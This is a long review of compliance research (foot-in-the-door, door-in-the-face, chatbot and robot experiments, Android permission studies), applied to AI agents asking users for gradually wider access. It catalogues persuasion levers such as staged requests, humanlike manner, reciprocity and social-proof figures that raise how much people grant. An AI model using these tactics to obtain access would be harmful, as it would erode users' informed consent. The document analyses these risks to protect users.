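Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski report in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* that no later study has found an effect as large as the original. They repeated the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 the small request raised agreement in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 it had no significant effect in either country, and compliance had fallen since 2003.

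These failures are weaker evidence than they may look. If the true rates are 58.5% and 41.5%, an experiment needs about 135 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they are 54.5% and 45.5%, it needs about 480 in each group. A small experiment will usually miss an effect of this size, and when it reaches statistical significance, it will exaggerate the effect. This may partly explain why the earliest results are so large, since Freedman and Fraser had 36 people or fewer in each group.

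The pooled estimates are therefore the best guide to how a small first request affects compliance when one person asks another, though the replications are a reason to favor the lower end. If the effect carried over to a product with millions of users, even nine more people in every hundred agreeing would matter a good deal.

### Six processes

The psychologist Jerry Burger reviewed three decades of research in *The Foot-in-the-Door Compliance Procedure* (1999). He argued that six processes affect whether people agree to the larger request, sometimes in opposite directions.

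Freedman and Fraser had self-perception in mind, meaning that people infer from their first yes what sort of person they are. Attribution concerns the reason people settle on for having agreed, which the requester can supply by telling them how generous they are. Consistency is the wish to act in line with what one has already done, and some people feel it more than others. Commitment grows as people put effort into something, so they are more likely to agree to a second request that continues the first. Conformity can raise or lower agreement, depending on whether people hear that many others agreed or only a few. Reactance, the urge to resist when one feels pushed, lowers agreement.

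On this account, a small request can increase later agreement, reduce it or have no effect, depending on which of six processes it triggers. This explains the mixed results better than any single process does, but it also makes the account harder to refute, because some combination of the six can fit almost any finding after the fact.

Self-perception is the most popular explanation, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Dolinski notes that the effect shrinks when experimenters pay people for the first act or when the person making the first request has a disability. In both cases people have an outside reason to agree, so they learn less about themselves from agreeing.

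Studies that tried to detect a change in self-image have usually failed. The only exception Dolinski knows of is a 2003 experiment by Burger and Caldwell. An accomplice posing as another participant asked people to write and sign a short statement in support of homeless people. Immediately afterward, participants rated their own altruism on a questionnaire. Those who had signed rated themselves as more altruistic, and their ratings predicted whether they agreed to help the homeless when someone telephoned several days later. Dolinski objects that the questionnaire itself may have made people think about their character, and that nobody has detected such a change a day or more after the first request.

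Dolinski's main objection is that the theory seems to ignore the other requests people receive between the small request and the large one. In the early experiments, an average of 4.4 days separated the two. Dolinski had 12 students keep a diary of every request they received over four days, and 12 others send a text message for each request over three days. The first group received 9.3 requests a day and agreed to 76% of them, while the second received 11.8 and agreed to 62%. At these rates, a participant in a typical experiment would receive 40 to 50 other requests between the experiment's two, and would refuse perhaps 10 to 20 of them. If agreeing to one small request can change a person's self-image, refusing this many others should change it back.

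Two dozen students are a small sample, and a defender of the theory could reply that it applies only when the two requests are similar. Dolinski answers that in 1966 even the first request least similar to the second had a strong effect. Gamian-Wilk nevertheless defends the theory in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, arguing that changes in self-image after the first act may raise compliance with the second request, and that the technique may consist of two strategies that work in different ways.

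Dolinski's objection is probably weaker for AI agents. An agent's requests all concern what it may do for the user, and they often appear in the same window, so the user has more reason to connect them than a householder had to connect a petition with a lawn sign.

### Does an agent's request meet the conditions?

Burger's review and the meta-analyses identify conditions that strengthen, cancel or reverse the effect. Typical requests from AI agents meet some of them:

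| Condition | Agreement to the larger request | Requests from an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The person carries out the first request | Higher | Met, because pressing "Allow" grants the access |
| The first request takes some effort | Higher | Rarely met by a one-click approval, more so when connecting an account |
| The second request continues the first | Higher | Often met, as when reading mail leads to drafting replies |
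| The requester calls the person helpful or a supporter | Higher | Depends on the product's wording |
| The person receives payment for the first act | Effect weaker or absent | Partly met, because the user receives a service in return |
| The same requester asks again at once | Can fall below the control group | Often met within a task, but not when weeks pass |
| The person has refused the first request | Lower | Met for some users |
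| The request serves a good cause | Needed for the effect | Usually unmet, because the user benefits |

In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied the delay between the two requests and whether the same person made both. The small request raised agreement if a different person made the larger request or if two days passed before it. When the same person asked again immediately, people agreed less often than a control group that had received no small request, perhaps because they had just done that person a favor and felt it was not their turn to do another.

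Dillard and colleagues had found no overall relation between delay and the size of the effect. The two results are compatible, because an average over many experiments combines those in which the same person made both requests with those in which a different person made the second.

An agent that asks for access to one app and then another within a few minutes is in the situation where the foot-in-the-door technique backfired. Ruth's assistant left about a month between its main requests, which is more favorable to the effect. It is also unclear who counts as the requester. When the assistant needs access to her inbox, the account provider shows her a consent page, and she may see the request as coming from the provider, the assistant or nobody in particular.

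The biggest difference is who benefits. Dillard and colleagues concluded that the technique works only when the topic is prosocial, and Burger's analysis excluded requests that benefited the person being asked. The results he pooled therefore come from people helping somebody else, whereas users normally give an agent access because they want something done. Their first grant also brings an immediate return, which resembles payment. Ruth shared her calendar because she wanted to know what her week looked like, so she doesn't need to conclude that she is a trusting person to explain why she did it.

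The experiments mostly didn't test requests that serve the user, so they don't rule out an effect for them. Commitment might be stronger for an agent than for a charity, because the user has spent time setting the agent up and each new permission builds on the last. The effect is most likely when weeks pass between requests and each request extends the one before, as when an agent asks to read mail, then to draft it, and then to send it. When an agent makes many requests in quick succession during a single task, the experiments between people give more reason to expect irritation than greater compliance.

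### Asking for too much first

People are also more likely to agree to a request after refusing a larger one. Robert Cialdini and colleagues demonstrated this door-in-the-face technique in 1975. They asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years as unpaid counselors to young offenders. After the students refused, the experimenter asked them instead to take a group of these young people to the zoo for an afternoon. Half agreed, compared with 17% of students who were asked only about the zoo trip.

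The usual explanation is reciprocity. People see the smaller request as a concession and feel that they should make one in return, as the psychologists who later replicated the experiment explain in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Their replication, *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* by Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, put the same questions to 410 people on the University of Cologne campus and found almost the same pattern of results as 45 years earlier. It is the only replication listed in FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in a database of replication studies.

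The average effect is again small. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), a meta-analysis, finds a correlation of .14 with what people say they will do, across 89 comparisons, and .08 with what they do, across 53. This difference is also a reason to be cautious about foot-in-the-door experiments, where a promise over the telephone may count as compliance. For permissions, the two measures are nearly the same because clicking to agree is what grants access.

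Dillard and colleagues found that door-in-the-face also needs a prosocial topic, and that it works only if the second request follows quickly. The self-perception account has difficulty explaining door-in-the-face, because people who refuse a request should conclude that they are not helpful. A defender of the account could say that the feeling of owing a concession is stronger than this effect for a short while, which would at least fit the finding about delay.

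If this technique works for AI agents, asking for everything at once may not protect users. Suppose an assistant requests access to the inbox, contacts, location and payment card together, and after a refusal asks only for the inbox. Some users might then grant inbox access that they would have refused had the assistant asked for nothing else. A researcher who wants to know how many people would refuse the whole package should therefore record their answer before asking for anything less.

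Door-in-the-face experiments don't provide that missing comparison, because the opening request isn't the sum of several smaller ones and researchers choose it so that almost everyone will refuse.

### When the change is gradual

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked whether people approve something more readily when it has grown step by step than when it appears suddenly. One of the two researchers no longer stands by the results of their four experiments, which once looked like a close laboratory parallel to permission creep.

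In the first experiment, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected an estimate of how much money it held. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but there was a one-in-ten chance of a check, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was off by more than 10%.

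The jar held about $10 in all 16 rounds. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to $14 in round 11. The other group saw the estimates rise by about 40 cents a round until they also reached $14 in round 11. From then on, both groups judged identical estimates. Approving a $14 estimate earned participants 56 cents but carried an expected penalty of 50 cents, for an expected gain of only about 6 cents.

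In the published results, the group that saw a gradual rise approved 52% of the $14 estimates, and the group that saw a jump approved 24%. In round 11, the rates were already 26% and 3%. In a second experiment, with 74 people, the approval rates over two rounds were 43% and 12%. Participants then gave their own estimates, which averaged $11.14 after a gradual rise and $10.23 after a jump. Their judgment had apparently moved toward the inflated figures but stayed well below $14.

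Both groups had made ten decisions before the estimates reached $14, so practice and fatigue should have been about equal, and only the path was different. Whatever one makes of the data, this design is useful because it separates the effect of the path from those of practice and fatigue better than foot-in-the-door experiments do. However, the design doesn't test either of the two comparisons exactly. The group that saw a jump had also been approving estimates, so it did not face the last step alone. There was also no package to refuse, because each estimate replaced the previous one and the approvals never added up to anything larger.

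The paper's results are no longer usable as evidence. In February 2025, Max Bazerman wrote on the paper's page at Many Co-Authors that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, which did not confirm the original findings, and that he had lost faith in the paper's claims. According to the same page, Francesca Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, and Bazerman never had the raw data. He and five of Gino's other coauthors had released the Many Co-Authors compilation in November 2023, when she was facing allegations of data fraud (The Harvard Crimson, 2023). Gino denies those allegations, which concern other work. Data Colada set them out in four blog posts, each about a different paper, beginning with *Clusterfake*.

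Experiments on people's own misconduct also compare gradual with abrupt change, with conflicting results. The University of North Carolina's Kenan-Flagler Business School describes research in which people behaved less ethically when temptations grew gradually than when they faced a large one all at once. They justified small lapses first and larger ones later. Putting people in a more vigilant frame of mind reduced the effect.

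In four experiments reported in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), participants were more likely to engage in severe corruption when they could do so directly than when they had already engaged in minor forms of it, the reverse of a foot-in-the-door effect. The payoffs were the same in both cases, so money does not explain the difference.

Unlike a person who takes a bribe, a user who lets an assistant send her mail has no sense of doing wrong to warn her. Even so, the bribery experiments are a reason not to assume that small steps always lead people further than one large step. One possible explanation is that people who approach a line gradually have more chances to notice it. Staged requests also give users several chances to notice, provided that each request shows what the agent can already do.

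## Experiments in which a computer, chatbot or robot asks

A small first request from a machine can also make people more likely to agree to a later one, but the size of the effect is uncertain because several of the experiments had flaws. The machines asked for donations, feedback or personal facts, never for lasting access to an account. But two field experiments on sign-up forms come closer than any experiment between people to comparing asking in stages with asking for everything at once.

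### Donations, feedback and robots

Gueguen and Jacob (2001), in *Fund-Raising on the Web*, invited 1,008 people from email lists to visit the website of a humanitarian organization. One group was asked to sign a petition and then to donate, while the control group was asked only to donate. More people complied with the donation request after the petition. Fleming, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Tell me more, tell me more*, describe what appears to be the same experiment and report that 4.9% of visitors donated after the petition and 1.6% without it. The website had no voice or face, so the foot-in-the-door effect doesn't seem to require a person making the request.

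A later online experiment used a bank's customer-service chatbot. The German participants asked it whether they could use their debit card in the United States. After answering, the chatbot asked some of them to rate the conversation with one to five stars, and then asked whether they would fill out a questionnaire lasting five to seven minutes. It asked the others only about the questionnaire. The researchers also gave some participants a more humanlike version of the chatbot, which called itself Alex, made small talk and responded to how they said they were feeling.

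| Agreed to the questionnaire | No small request | Star rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 63% | 77% |
| Humanlike chatbot | 84% | 95% |

After adjustment for age, gender and several attitudes, asking for the rating first multiplied the odds of agreement by about 2.5, and the humanlike design multiplied them by about 4. A friendly manner may therefore do more to lead people to consent to an agent's requests than careful ordering of those requests.

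The star-rating result is less secure than it looks because the researchers excluded 22 people who declined to give a rating. All 22 must have been in the groups that received this small request, so only those groups lost their least cooperative members. Assuming those groups made up about half of the final sample of 153, counting the 22 as refusing the questionnaire would lower the groups' agreement rate from about 86% to 67%. That is below the roughly 74% in the groups without a small request. If half of the 22 would have agreed, the rate would be about 78%, which leaves only a small gain.

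The researchers measured social presence, the sense of dealing with another person, and found that it accounted for much of the effect of the humanlike design. But the small request worked no better for people who felt more social presence. The researchers concluded that the request works through a desire for self-consistency, which they did not measure. In experiments between people, an immediate second request from the same person had lowered agreement. This study may not have shown a similar drop because choosing a number of stars is too small a favor to make people feel they have done their share, or because the removal of the 22 hid it.

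Results with robots are mixed. One experiment found a foot-in-the-door effect in conversation with a robot. In another, a robot tried the door-in-the-face technique. Surprisingly many people accepted its extreme opening request, while fewer accepted the small one than in the original experiment with students. This comparison is weak evidence because the experiments tested different people decades apart. But if people accept large requests more readily from machines than from strangers, a full request from an agent might succeed more often than the experiments between people suggest.

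### Asking for the same data twice

At the University of East Anglia, Fleming and colleagues tested whether people disclose more personal data when a computer asks a second time. They ran a laboratory experiment with real data and then a larger one online.

In the first experiment, 27 students answered up to 67 questions about themselves, including their height, phone number, views on abortion and sexual fantasies. One to three days later they came to a laboratory, where a computer presented the same items from least to most intrusive. For each item, they decided whether to sell their answer for publication on a website for two weeks. Every item sold raised their chance of winning £5, and the first refusal ended the round. The researchers never published anything, but all the participants said afterward that they had believed the information would become public.

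The participants then made the same choices about a stranger's data, and then about their own again, for another two weeks and another possible £5. They sold an average of 38.7 items of their own data in the first round and 43.0 in the last. Because the list ran from mild to intrusive, the additional items were more sensitive than anything the same person had sold before. Before the last round, the researchers told half of the participants that a stranger's choices would replace their first-round choices, but this loss of control made no significant difference.

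The online experiment asked 132 students about hypothetical sales. Each student marked the first item they would not sell on a list of 70, answered personality questionnaires, and then marked the list again. The average rose from 25.3 items to 27.8. Most students (104) gave the same answer both times, while 18 went further down the list by an average of 24 items and 10 moved back up by an average of 10. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so the finding depends more on how far a few students moved than on how many moved.

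The students also completed a questionnaire about privacy before and after. Their average concern rose from 85.4 to 86.2 on a scale from 15 to 105, which was not a statistically significant difference. In the laboratory experiment, the researchers measured concern only once, before the session, and it was unrelated to how much people sold. Fleming and colleagues conclude that repeated requests can change what people disclose without changing how much they care about privacy. They suggest that this helps explain the "privacy paradox", the gap between the concern people express and what they do.

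This conclusion needs some caution because the questionnaire asks about general attitudes, such as whether companies collect too much personal information. The median student finished the whole online survey in 12 minutes, and such attitudes would probably not change in that time, whatever happened in between. The researchers also didn't ask whether the students wanted to take back the additional items, so the results can't show permission creep.

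The first request also may not have caused the increase. No group received only the second request, so people who had never seen the list might have sold just as much at that point. Participants could have become used to the questions, or more interested in the prize. The experiments therefore don't show whether people would refuse the last step if it came alone.

The second request was also no larger than the first, whereas in a standard foot-in-the-door experiment it is larger. The closest parallel is an assistant that asks again for access its user has already declined. These results give some reason to think that if Ruth had refused to share her inbox in April, she might have agreed when asked again in May, even though she was just as concerned about her privacy.

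### Mild or intrusive questions first

Agents often ask for mild access before sensitive access, but there is evidence that this order can make people more guarded. Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein (2012) varied the order of intrusive questions. *Disclosure decisions* (Themistocleous, Pagiaslis and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in that research disclosed more about sensitive and embarrassing matters when the most intrusive questions came first than when the questions became steadily more intrusive. The proposed explanation is that later questions seem less threatening after a very intrusive one. This resembles the door-in-the-face technique, except that nobody has to refuse the first question.

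When questions escalate, the same comparison should work against the person asking, because each question looks worse than the ones before it. Ruth's assistant began with her calendar, so its request for a payment card in June should have seemed unusually bold. If her reference point had shifted instead, the extra step would have looked small.

Themistocleous and colleagues tested the order again and found that people answered more questions when the mild ones came first. They asked 1,276 people in Britain 18 questions on subjects including drug use, medical conditions and shopping, on behalf of a fictional data company, and participants could decline any question. An earlier sample of 122 people had rated how invasive each question was. Participants who received the questions in rising order of invasiveness answered 93.9% of them, compared with 89.8% in falling order and 91.4% in random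 order. The rising order differed significantly from both of the others, but the gain over the falling order was only about three-quarters of a question per person.

The two results may be compatible. The newer experiment's percentages are averages over all 18 questions, so the gain could have come largely from the mild ones. Themistocleous and colleagues suggest that people who begin by refusing an invasive question go on to refuse easier ones. A falling order might then obtain more of the most sensitive facts but fewer facts overall. The distinction matters for agents because their most sensitive permissions can lead to far more harm than the mild ones, and a rising order could increase the number of grants without making the dangerous ones more likely.

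The same experiment tested two other influences that an agent's designer could use. Participants answered 94.0% of the questions when told that over 90% of other people had answered a question, compared with 89.4% when told that fewer than 45% had. Explaining why the company wanted the information raised the rate slightly, to 93.3%, from 92.0% when no statement came before the question. Themistocleous and colleagues report that explanations work best in a rising sequence (95.2%, against 91.8% in a falling one), but the confidence interval for that difference includes zero.

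These experiments compare different orders of the same questions. They don't show whether people would refuse the most intrusive question if it were asked alone, or how many would refuse if they had to accept or reject all the questions at once.

### One long form or several short ones

Ilany-Tzur and Fink (2020), in *A Digital Foot-in-the-Door*, tested two changes to the sign-up procedure of a digital banking startup. They varied whether the questions appeared on one page or several, which is close to the difference between a full request and staged requests, and whether the questions came in rising order of intrusiveness. Using several pages and asking the least intrusive questions first each increased both disclosure and the number of people who became active users.

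Ilany-Tzur and Fink (2026) added a second field experiment, in a Facebook community of university alumni, and reported in *Foot-in-the-door Mechanisms for Increasing Information Disclosure Online* that both changes significantly increased disclosure there too. Fink told Ben-Gurion University that the aim was to show people would disclose more "simply by manipulating the way information items (name, address, email) were presented".

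This is the best evidence from machine requests on the second comparison, whether people would refuse the whole package if asked for it all at once. The sign-up procedure asked for the same items either way, and people disclosed more when the items were spread over several pages. The result is also relevant to a doubt left by the experiments between people, where a small request seemed to help only when the larger one served a good cause. People sign up for a bank account for their own benefit, as do most people who connect an account to an agent.

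The difference between one page and several has other possible explanations. A long page may put people off because it looks tedious, even if they don't mind giving the information. A comparison with an equally long page of harmless questions would help to separate tedium from privacy concerns. People who have finished one page may also continue to avoid wasting the effort. If a site saves each page as the user completes it, someone who gives up on the third has already submitted the first two, whereas someone who abandons a single long page may have submitted nothing. Staged requests could then collect more information even if no one became more willing to finish.

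The last possibility applies directly to agents. If Ruth had stopped granting access in May, her assistant would still have had access to her calendar and inbox. It would have had no access at all if it had asked for everything on one screen in March and she had closed that screen.

### When the machine gives something first

An assistant usually does something useful before it asks for more, and that help alone may make people more likely to agree. In an experiment Youngme Moon published in 2000, a computer told people trivial facts about itself, such as how fast it could run, before asking questions as personal as what their biggest disappointment in life had been. These people disclosed more than those who received only the questions. Moon attributed this to reciprocity, meaning that people answer one disclosure with another, even when the first comes from a machine.

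In *From web forms to chatbots*, Adam and Benlian study consistency and reciprocity as reasons people disclose information to websites. According to Themistocleous and colleagues, they found that a chatbot was more likely to obtain users' email addresses if it first gave them useful information.

Reciprocity could lead people to grant more access without any foot-in-the-door effect. Ruth's assistant had told her about her week and answered her friends' emails before it asked for a card, so she may have felt it had earned the card. Her earlier permissions made that help possible, but the help could have swayed her even if someone else had set up the access. An experiment on the effect of agreeing to an earlier request would therefore need to give the control group equally useful help.

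### Facts and permissions

Unlike disclosing a fact, which happens once, granting a permission also covers future acts for as long as it stays in force. A person who types in a phone number knows what she is giving away, but when Ruth shared her inbox in April, she also gave access to letters her doctor had not yet written. Permission to send mail or spend money is even harder to judge in advance, because its effects depend on what the agent later decides to do.

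Kumar et al. (2026), in *Navigating a Changing Privacy Landscape*, note that most earlier research on disclosure concerns information people provide for the first time. They compare requests to provide data with requests to keep or delete it. The question of keeping matters at least as much for permissions, since an agent's access usually continues if the user does nothing. An experiment that ends when the participant discloses a fact can't show whether she would choose to leave a permission in place a month later.

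Permissions are easier to undo than disclosures in one respect, since Ruth can disconnect her inbox to stop the assistant from reading new mail but can't make someone forget her phone number. People may therefore grant access to information more readily than they would disclose it, expecting to withdraw the permission if something goes wrong. They could then agree to a first request more readily than the disclosure experiments suggest, even though withdrawing the permission may come too late.

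The results apply best to the setup of a new agent, where a person goes through several screens in a few minutes and is asked for a little more access on each. Splitting up the requests would probably increase what people grant in that setting. The results are harder to extend to requests that arrive weeks apart during real tasks. The banking chatbot selected its replies from prepared answers and made its requests at a fixed point in the conversation. An assistant built on a language model can ask when its user most wants the result, and explain the request in terms of the task she has just given it. None of these experiments tested an assistant that did this while asking for progressively wider access.

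## Field studies of permissions in mobile apps

Mobile phones provide the longest record of software asking people for more access. Unlike the sign-up forms and chatbots in the experiments, phone apps ask for lasting permissions on devices that people use every day. Android developers list the permissions an app may use in a file called the manifest, so researchers can compare the manifests of successive versions to see how an app's requests have changed. These lists have tended to grow. But until 2015 Android asked users for all of an app's permissions at once, and that system probably obtained more access than the staged requests that replaced it.

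### How apps' requests have grown

In *Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem*, Wei, Gomez and colleagues (2012) followed 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions between 2009 and 2012. New versions added a permission 857 times and dropped one 183 times. Fewer than 2% of these changes were explained by changes in Android itself. About two-thirds of the increases included at least one "dangerous" permission, Android's term for one that exposes private data or sensitive phone functions and therefore needs the user's approval.

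About 45% of the apps in Wei and colleagues' study ended up requesting permissions they never used, which violates the principle of least privilege. About 12% stopped requesting more permissions than they used, and Facebook's app removed many of the dangerous permissions it had added early on. The study chose popular apps that had released new versions every year, so these apps may have gained more features, and more permissions with them, than most.

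In *To Update or Not to Update*, Taylor and Martinovic (2017) found slower growth in a much larger sample. They took regular snapshots of Google's app store from October 2014 to September 2016 and compared the 380,843 apps that appeared in all of them. The average number of dangerous permissions rose from 3.40 to 3.58 among apps with over a million downloads, and rose less among the others. In an average quarter, 1.87% of apps added permissions and 1.42% removed some. Removals were more common than additions in two of the six quarters.

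Free apps and popular apps were more likely to add permissions. Among apps with few downloads, permission to change the user's calendar was both the most common addition and the most common removal. Taylor and Martinovic suspect that inexperienced developers were using app-building tools that switched this permission on and off. Apps can therefore gain permissions without their developers intending it.

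The same pattern appears beyond phones. *Who's Watching You Zoom?* (2025), a study of third-party Zoom apps, concludes that apps on any platform tend to accumulate permissions over time and as they become more popular.

These studies count the permissions that developers requested, so they don't address either of the two comparisons. A longer list of permissions may come with features that users want, and the counts don't show how many users agreed. They do show that apps often request more permissions as they develop, even when nobody has designed a sequence of requests to wear people down.

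### How one grant can cover later ones

Android sorts dangerous permissions into groups, such as contacts, location and SMS (text messages). Since 2015, a user who grants one permission from a group has in effect approved the rest of it too. The rule works like this:

1. A user installs an app that fills in the login codes she receives by text message. When the app first tries to read a message, Android asks her whether to allow it access to SMS.
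2. She presses "Allow". The app can now read her messages but can't send any, because its manifest doesn't list permission to send.
3. Months later, the developer releases a version whose manifest lists both permissions.
4. Her phone installs the update automatically.
5. Because the app already has one permission from the SMS group, Android grants the new one without asking her.
6. In the phone's settings she finds a single switch for the whole group. She can't stop the app from sending messages without also stopping it from reading them.

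Access to Ruth's mailbox was risky because it combined reading and sending. Here the app gets the same combination, but it gains permission to send without asking the user. She had no reason to think about sending in the first step, when the app couldn't yet do it, though one could argue that she agreed to the whole group because the dialog named it.

Google introduced the rule to spare users repeated prompts. But it weakened their control in one respect, because they previously had to approve any new dangerous permission before an update would install.

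In *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps*, Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2020) compared 2.9 million app releases from two collections to find apps that had benefited from the rule. About 17% of apps in ApkPure, an alternative app store, had at some point requested a permission that Android would grant automatically, compared with about 7% in AndroZoo, a research archive.

Both figures overstate how often apps gained new access. They include many apps that asked to read the phone's storage when they could already write to it, or asked for approximate location when they already had the exact one. Calciati and colleagues left these cases out when they broke the results down by permission. Adding up the remaining cases suggests that at most about 12% of the ApkPure apps and 3% of the AndroZoo apps gained any new access.

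Some of those gains exposed private data, though. The researchers found that apps contained working code for at least 56% of the automatically granted permissions. One keyboard app with over 100 million installations had permission to read the state of the phone, for example to close the keyboard when a call came in. That permission was enough for a later version to gain access to the call history, and this version contained code that sent the history to a company server. A children's quiz about good manners requested access to the list of accounts on the phone. Two days later, a new version added access to contacts and uploaded the whole contact list as soon as it started.

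Android still lets an app that has been granted one permission gain another from the same group without asking the user. Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026) tested this in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* on phones running Android 16. They granted a test app one permission, then updated the app to a version that requested another from the same group. In all nine groups, Android granted the second permission without a prompt.

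Akanji and colleagues compared the manifests of 2.2 million apps with at least two versions and found that 17% had gained permissions from a group the app already used. In 1,057 cases, an app that could read text messages became able to send them. The 17% probably includes some apps whose new permissions gave them no new access, because the study counted every new permission of this kind. For 23% of the apps that gained permissions, the two versions came from different app stores, so a user might never have received one as an update to the other.

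The number of apps gaining permissions this way has fallen from about 22,000 in 2016 to between 500 and 2,700 a year from 2022 to 2024. One reason may be that Google has split some of the permission groups. Since 2018, for instance, permission to read the phone's state no longer also gives access to the call history. But the apps that still gain permissions this way now gain more each, an average of over 3.5 in 2023 and 2024, compared with fewer than two up to 2021.

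Malicious developers account for only a small part of this. Of the apps that had gained permissions within a group, 1.6% triggered warnings from at least 20 antivirus programs. Akanji and colleagues also ran their own monitoring app for 96 days on a phone with 214 apps. It detected 23 silent permission gains by 13 apps, some with over a billion installations. A notification for each gain would have interrupted the phone's owner about once every four days, which suggests Google could tell users about these changes without causing much approval fatigue.

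The group rule can't produce a foot-in-the-door effect, because the user is never asked a second time. It can still clearly lead to permission creep, since a user who agrees to a small request turns out to have granted much broader access. A programmer who saves a broad standing rule for a coding agent takes a similar risk, but she can see the wildcard that makes the rule broad.

### From one list to separate requests

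Android 6.0, released in October 2015, replaced the list at installation with requests during use. This is the nearest thing in the history of phones to an experiment comparing a full request with staged ones, although Google changed several things together:

| | Before Android 6.0 | Since Android 6.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When users see the requests | All at installation | When the app first needs each one |
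| Possible answers | Accept everything or do without the app | Allow or deny each group |
| An update adds a dangerous permission | The user must approve it before the update installs | No new request if the app already has one from the same group |
| Withdrawing a permission | Uninstall the app | Switch off the group in settings |

Few people read Android's old permission list. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online, and 17% said they had looked at permissions the last time they downloaded an app. In a laboratory study, the researchers watched 24 people choose and install a coupon app on their own phones. Four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but ignored it, and ten had never noticed it.

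Reading the list of permissions didn't help much either. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. In the laboratory, the researchers asked 25 people to look at the permissions of an app they had recently used and say whether it could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine answered correctly. Most of those who were wrong overestimated what the app could do because they guessed from broad headings such as "Phone calls".

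In the survey, 57% of respondents said they had at least once decided against installing an app because of its permissions. That figure is probably too high, because the question came after a quiz about permissions and the "yes" answers were listed first. In the laboratory, where interviewers asked for details, five of 25 participants could describe a case. The old list therefore deterred some people from installing some apps, but people usually didn't read it.

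Felt and colleagues also found signs of approval fatigue. Three people said they had stopped looking at permissions. Another had worried about sharing her location until she noticed that many apps asked for it. Her standards had slipped over a series of requests, though the requests came from different apps and each appeared in a full list of permissions.

### What people would have blocked

A person can accept an app's list of permissions and still object to some of the ways the app later uses them. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) lent 36 people modified phones to use in place of their own for a week. The phones ran a version of Android with the old permission list. They recorded 27 million times that apps used a permission, and took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions, such as those for location, text messages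 and browsing history.

At the end of the week, the researchers showed each participant some of the screenshots, explained what the app had been doing at that moment, and asked whether they would have blocked it. Participants would have blocked 149 of the 423 accesses, or 35%, and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. The most common reason was that the access seemed unrelated to the app's purpose; one participant, for example, couldn't see why an alarm clock needed his location.

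People who had accepted whole packages would thus have refused a good part of what the packages allowed. This is the reverse of the worry about staged requests. The researchers selected screenshots to cover a wide range of apps and permissions, so the 35% is not an estimate for all accesses. Participants also gave up nothing by saying "I would have blocked that" a few days later, when the app had already done its job.

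The recordings also show a problem with staged requests. Three-quarters of the 27 million accesses happened when the user had no visible sign that the app was running, most often because the screen was off. Android now asks when an app first needs a permission, usually while the user is looking at the app. The user may have a good reason to agree to that first use and still object to later ones. For this reason, Wijesekera and colleagues argued against asking only on first use. The same problem arises when an AI agent asks to read an inbox to find one address and keeps the access afterward.

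### How often people refuse a single request

Once people could answer requests separately, they refused about one in six. *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 Americans on their own phones for six weeks. The participants granted 2,239 requests (84%) and denied 437. The refusal rate ranged from 10% for the calendar to 23% for the microphone. About half of the participants refused at least one of the requests that the researchers asked follow-up questions about.

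A short questionnaire appeared soon after many of the decisions. The leading reasons for refusing, each given in about 40% of cases, were that the app shouldn't need the permission, that it would probably work without it, and that the user could grant it later. People seem to have been thinking about the purpose of a request, which the old list had made difficult. They also knew that they would lose little by refusing, whereas under the old system they would have had to go without the app.

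Participants sometimes granted permissions reluctantly. Immediately after granting one, they were comfortable with their choice 90% of the time. At the end of the six weeks, the researchers asked participants how comfortable they would be with a particular app having a particular kind of data, without mentioning that the app already had it. In 29% of cases, participants were not at all comfortable.

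Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring permission creep, because participants answered questions about access their apps had accumulated. However, some of the permissions dated from before the study, and the final question described a specific use, such as knowing who was calling, which may sound worse than permission to access the phone. People may also want to keep a permission they are uncomfortable with because the app is useful.

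The participants may have been more willing to share data than most people, so a representative sample might refuse permission requests more often. To take part, participants had to install an app that could read permission dialogs on their screens, and 34 of the 193 people recruited never finished setting it up.

Asking for permission during use also has a drawback. *Mobile App Runtime Permissions and the Privacy Paradox* (2026), which tracked the decisions of Android users in China, notes that these prompts interrupt people in the middle of a task and may undermine meaningful consent. Ruth's assistant likewise asked for access to her inbox while she was waiting for an address.

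### Which system obtained more access

Suppose an app wants four permissions. Under the old system, everyone who installed it granted all four. If people have an 84% chance of granting each separate request, and their answers are independent, only about half of them will grant all four. The real share is probably higher, because some people refuse nearly every request and others refuse almost none, but still below 100%.

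On these figures, the old list would have led to less access overall if it had deterred more than 16% of the people who would otherwise have installed the app. Only about 17% of the people Felt and colleagues studied looked at the list at all, so almost everyone who looked would have had to decide against installing the app. That seems very unlikely for an ordinary app.

Calciati and colleagues note that most developers used to request extra permissions in an app's first version so that later versions could use them without a new approval. Staged requests make this harder, although the group rule still allows some of it.

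Developers' behavior suggests the same thing. An app moved to the new system only when its developer updated it for Android 6.0. *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store* (2016) noted that some developers kept the old list by targeting earlier versions. In *Delaying Informed Consent*, Mayya and Viswanathan (2019) tracked 13,599 of the most popular apps for 24 months. Developers had about three years to upgrade, and those whose apps had requested more permissions than they needed tended to wait longer.

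Viswanathan told Maryland Today, the University of Maryland's news site, that the researchers had expected practical problems to explain the delays, but the pattern suggested "a strategic intent". The developers with the most to lose apparently believed that the full list served them better, though they could have been wrong.

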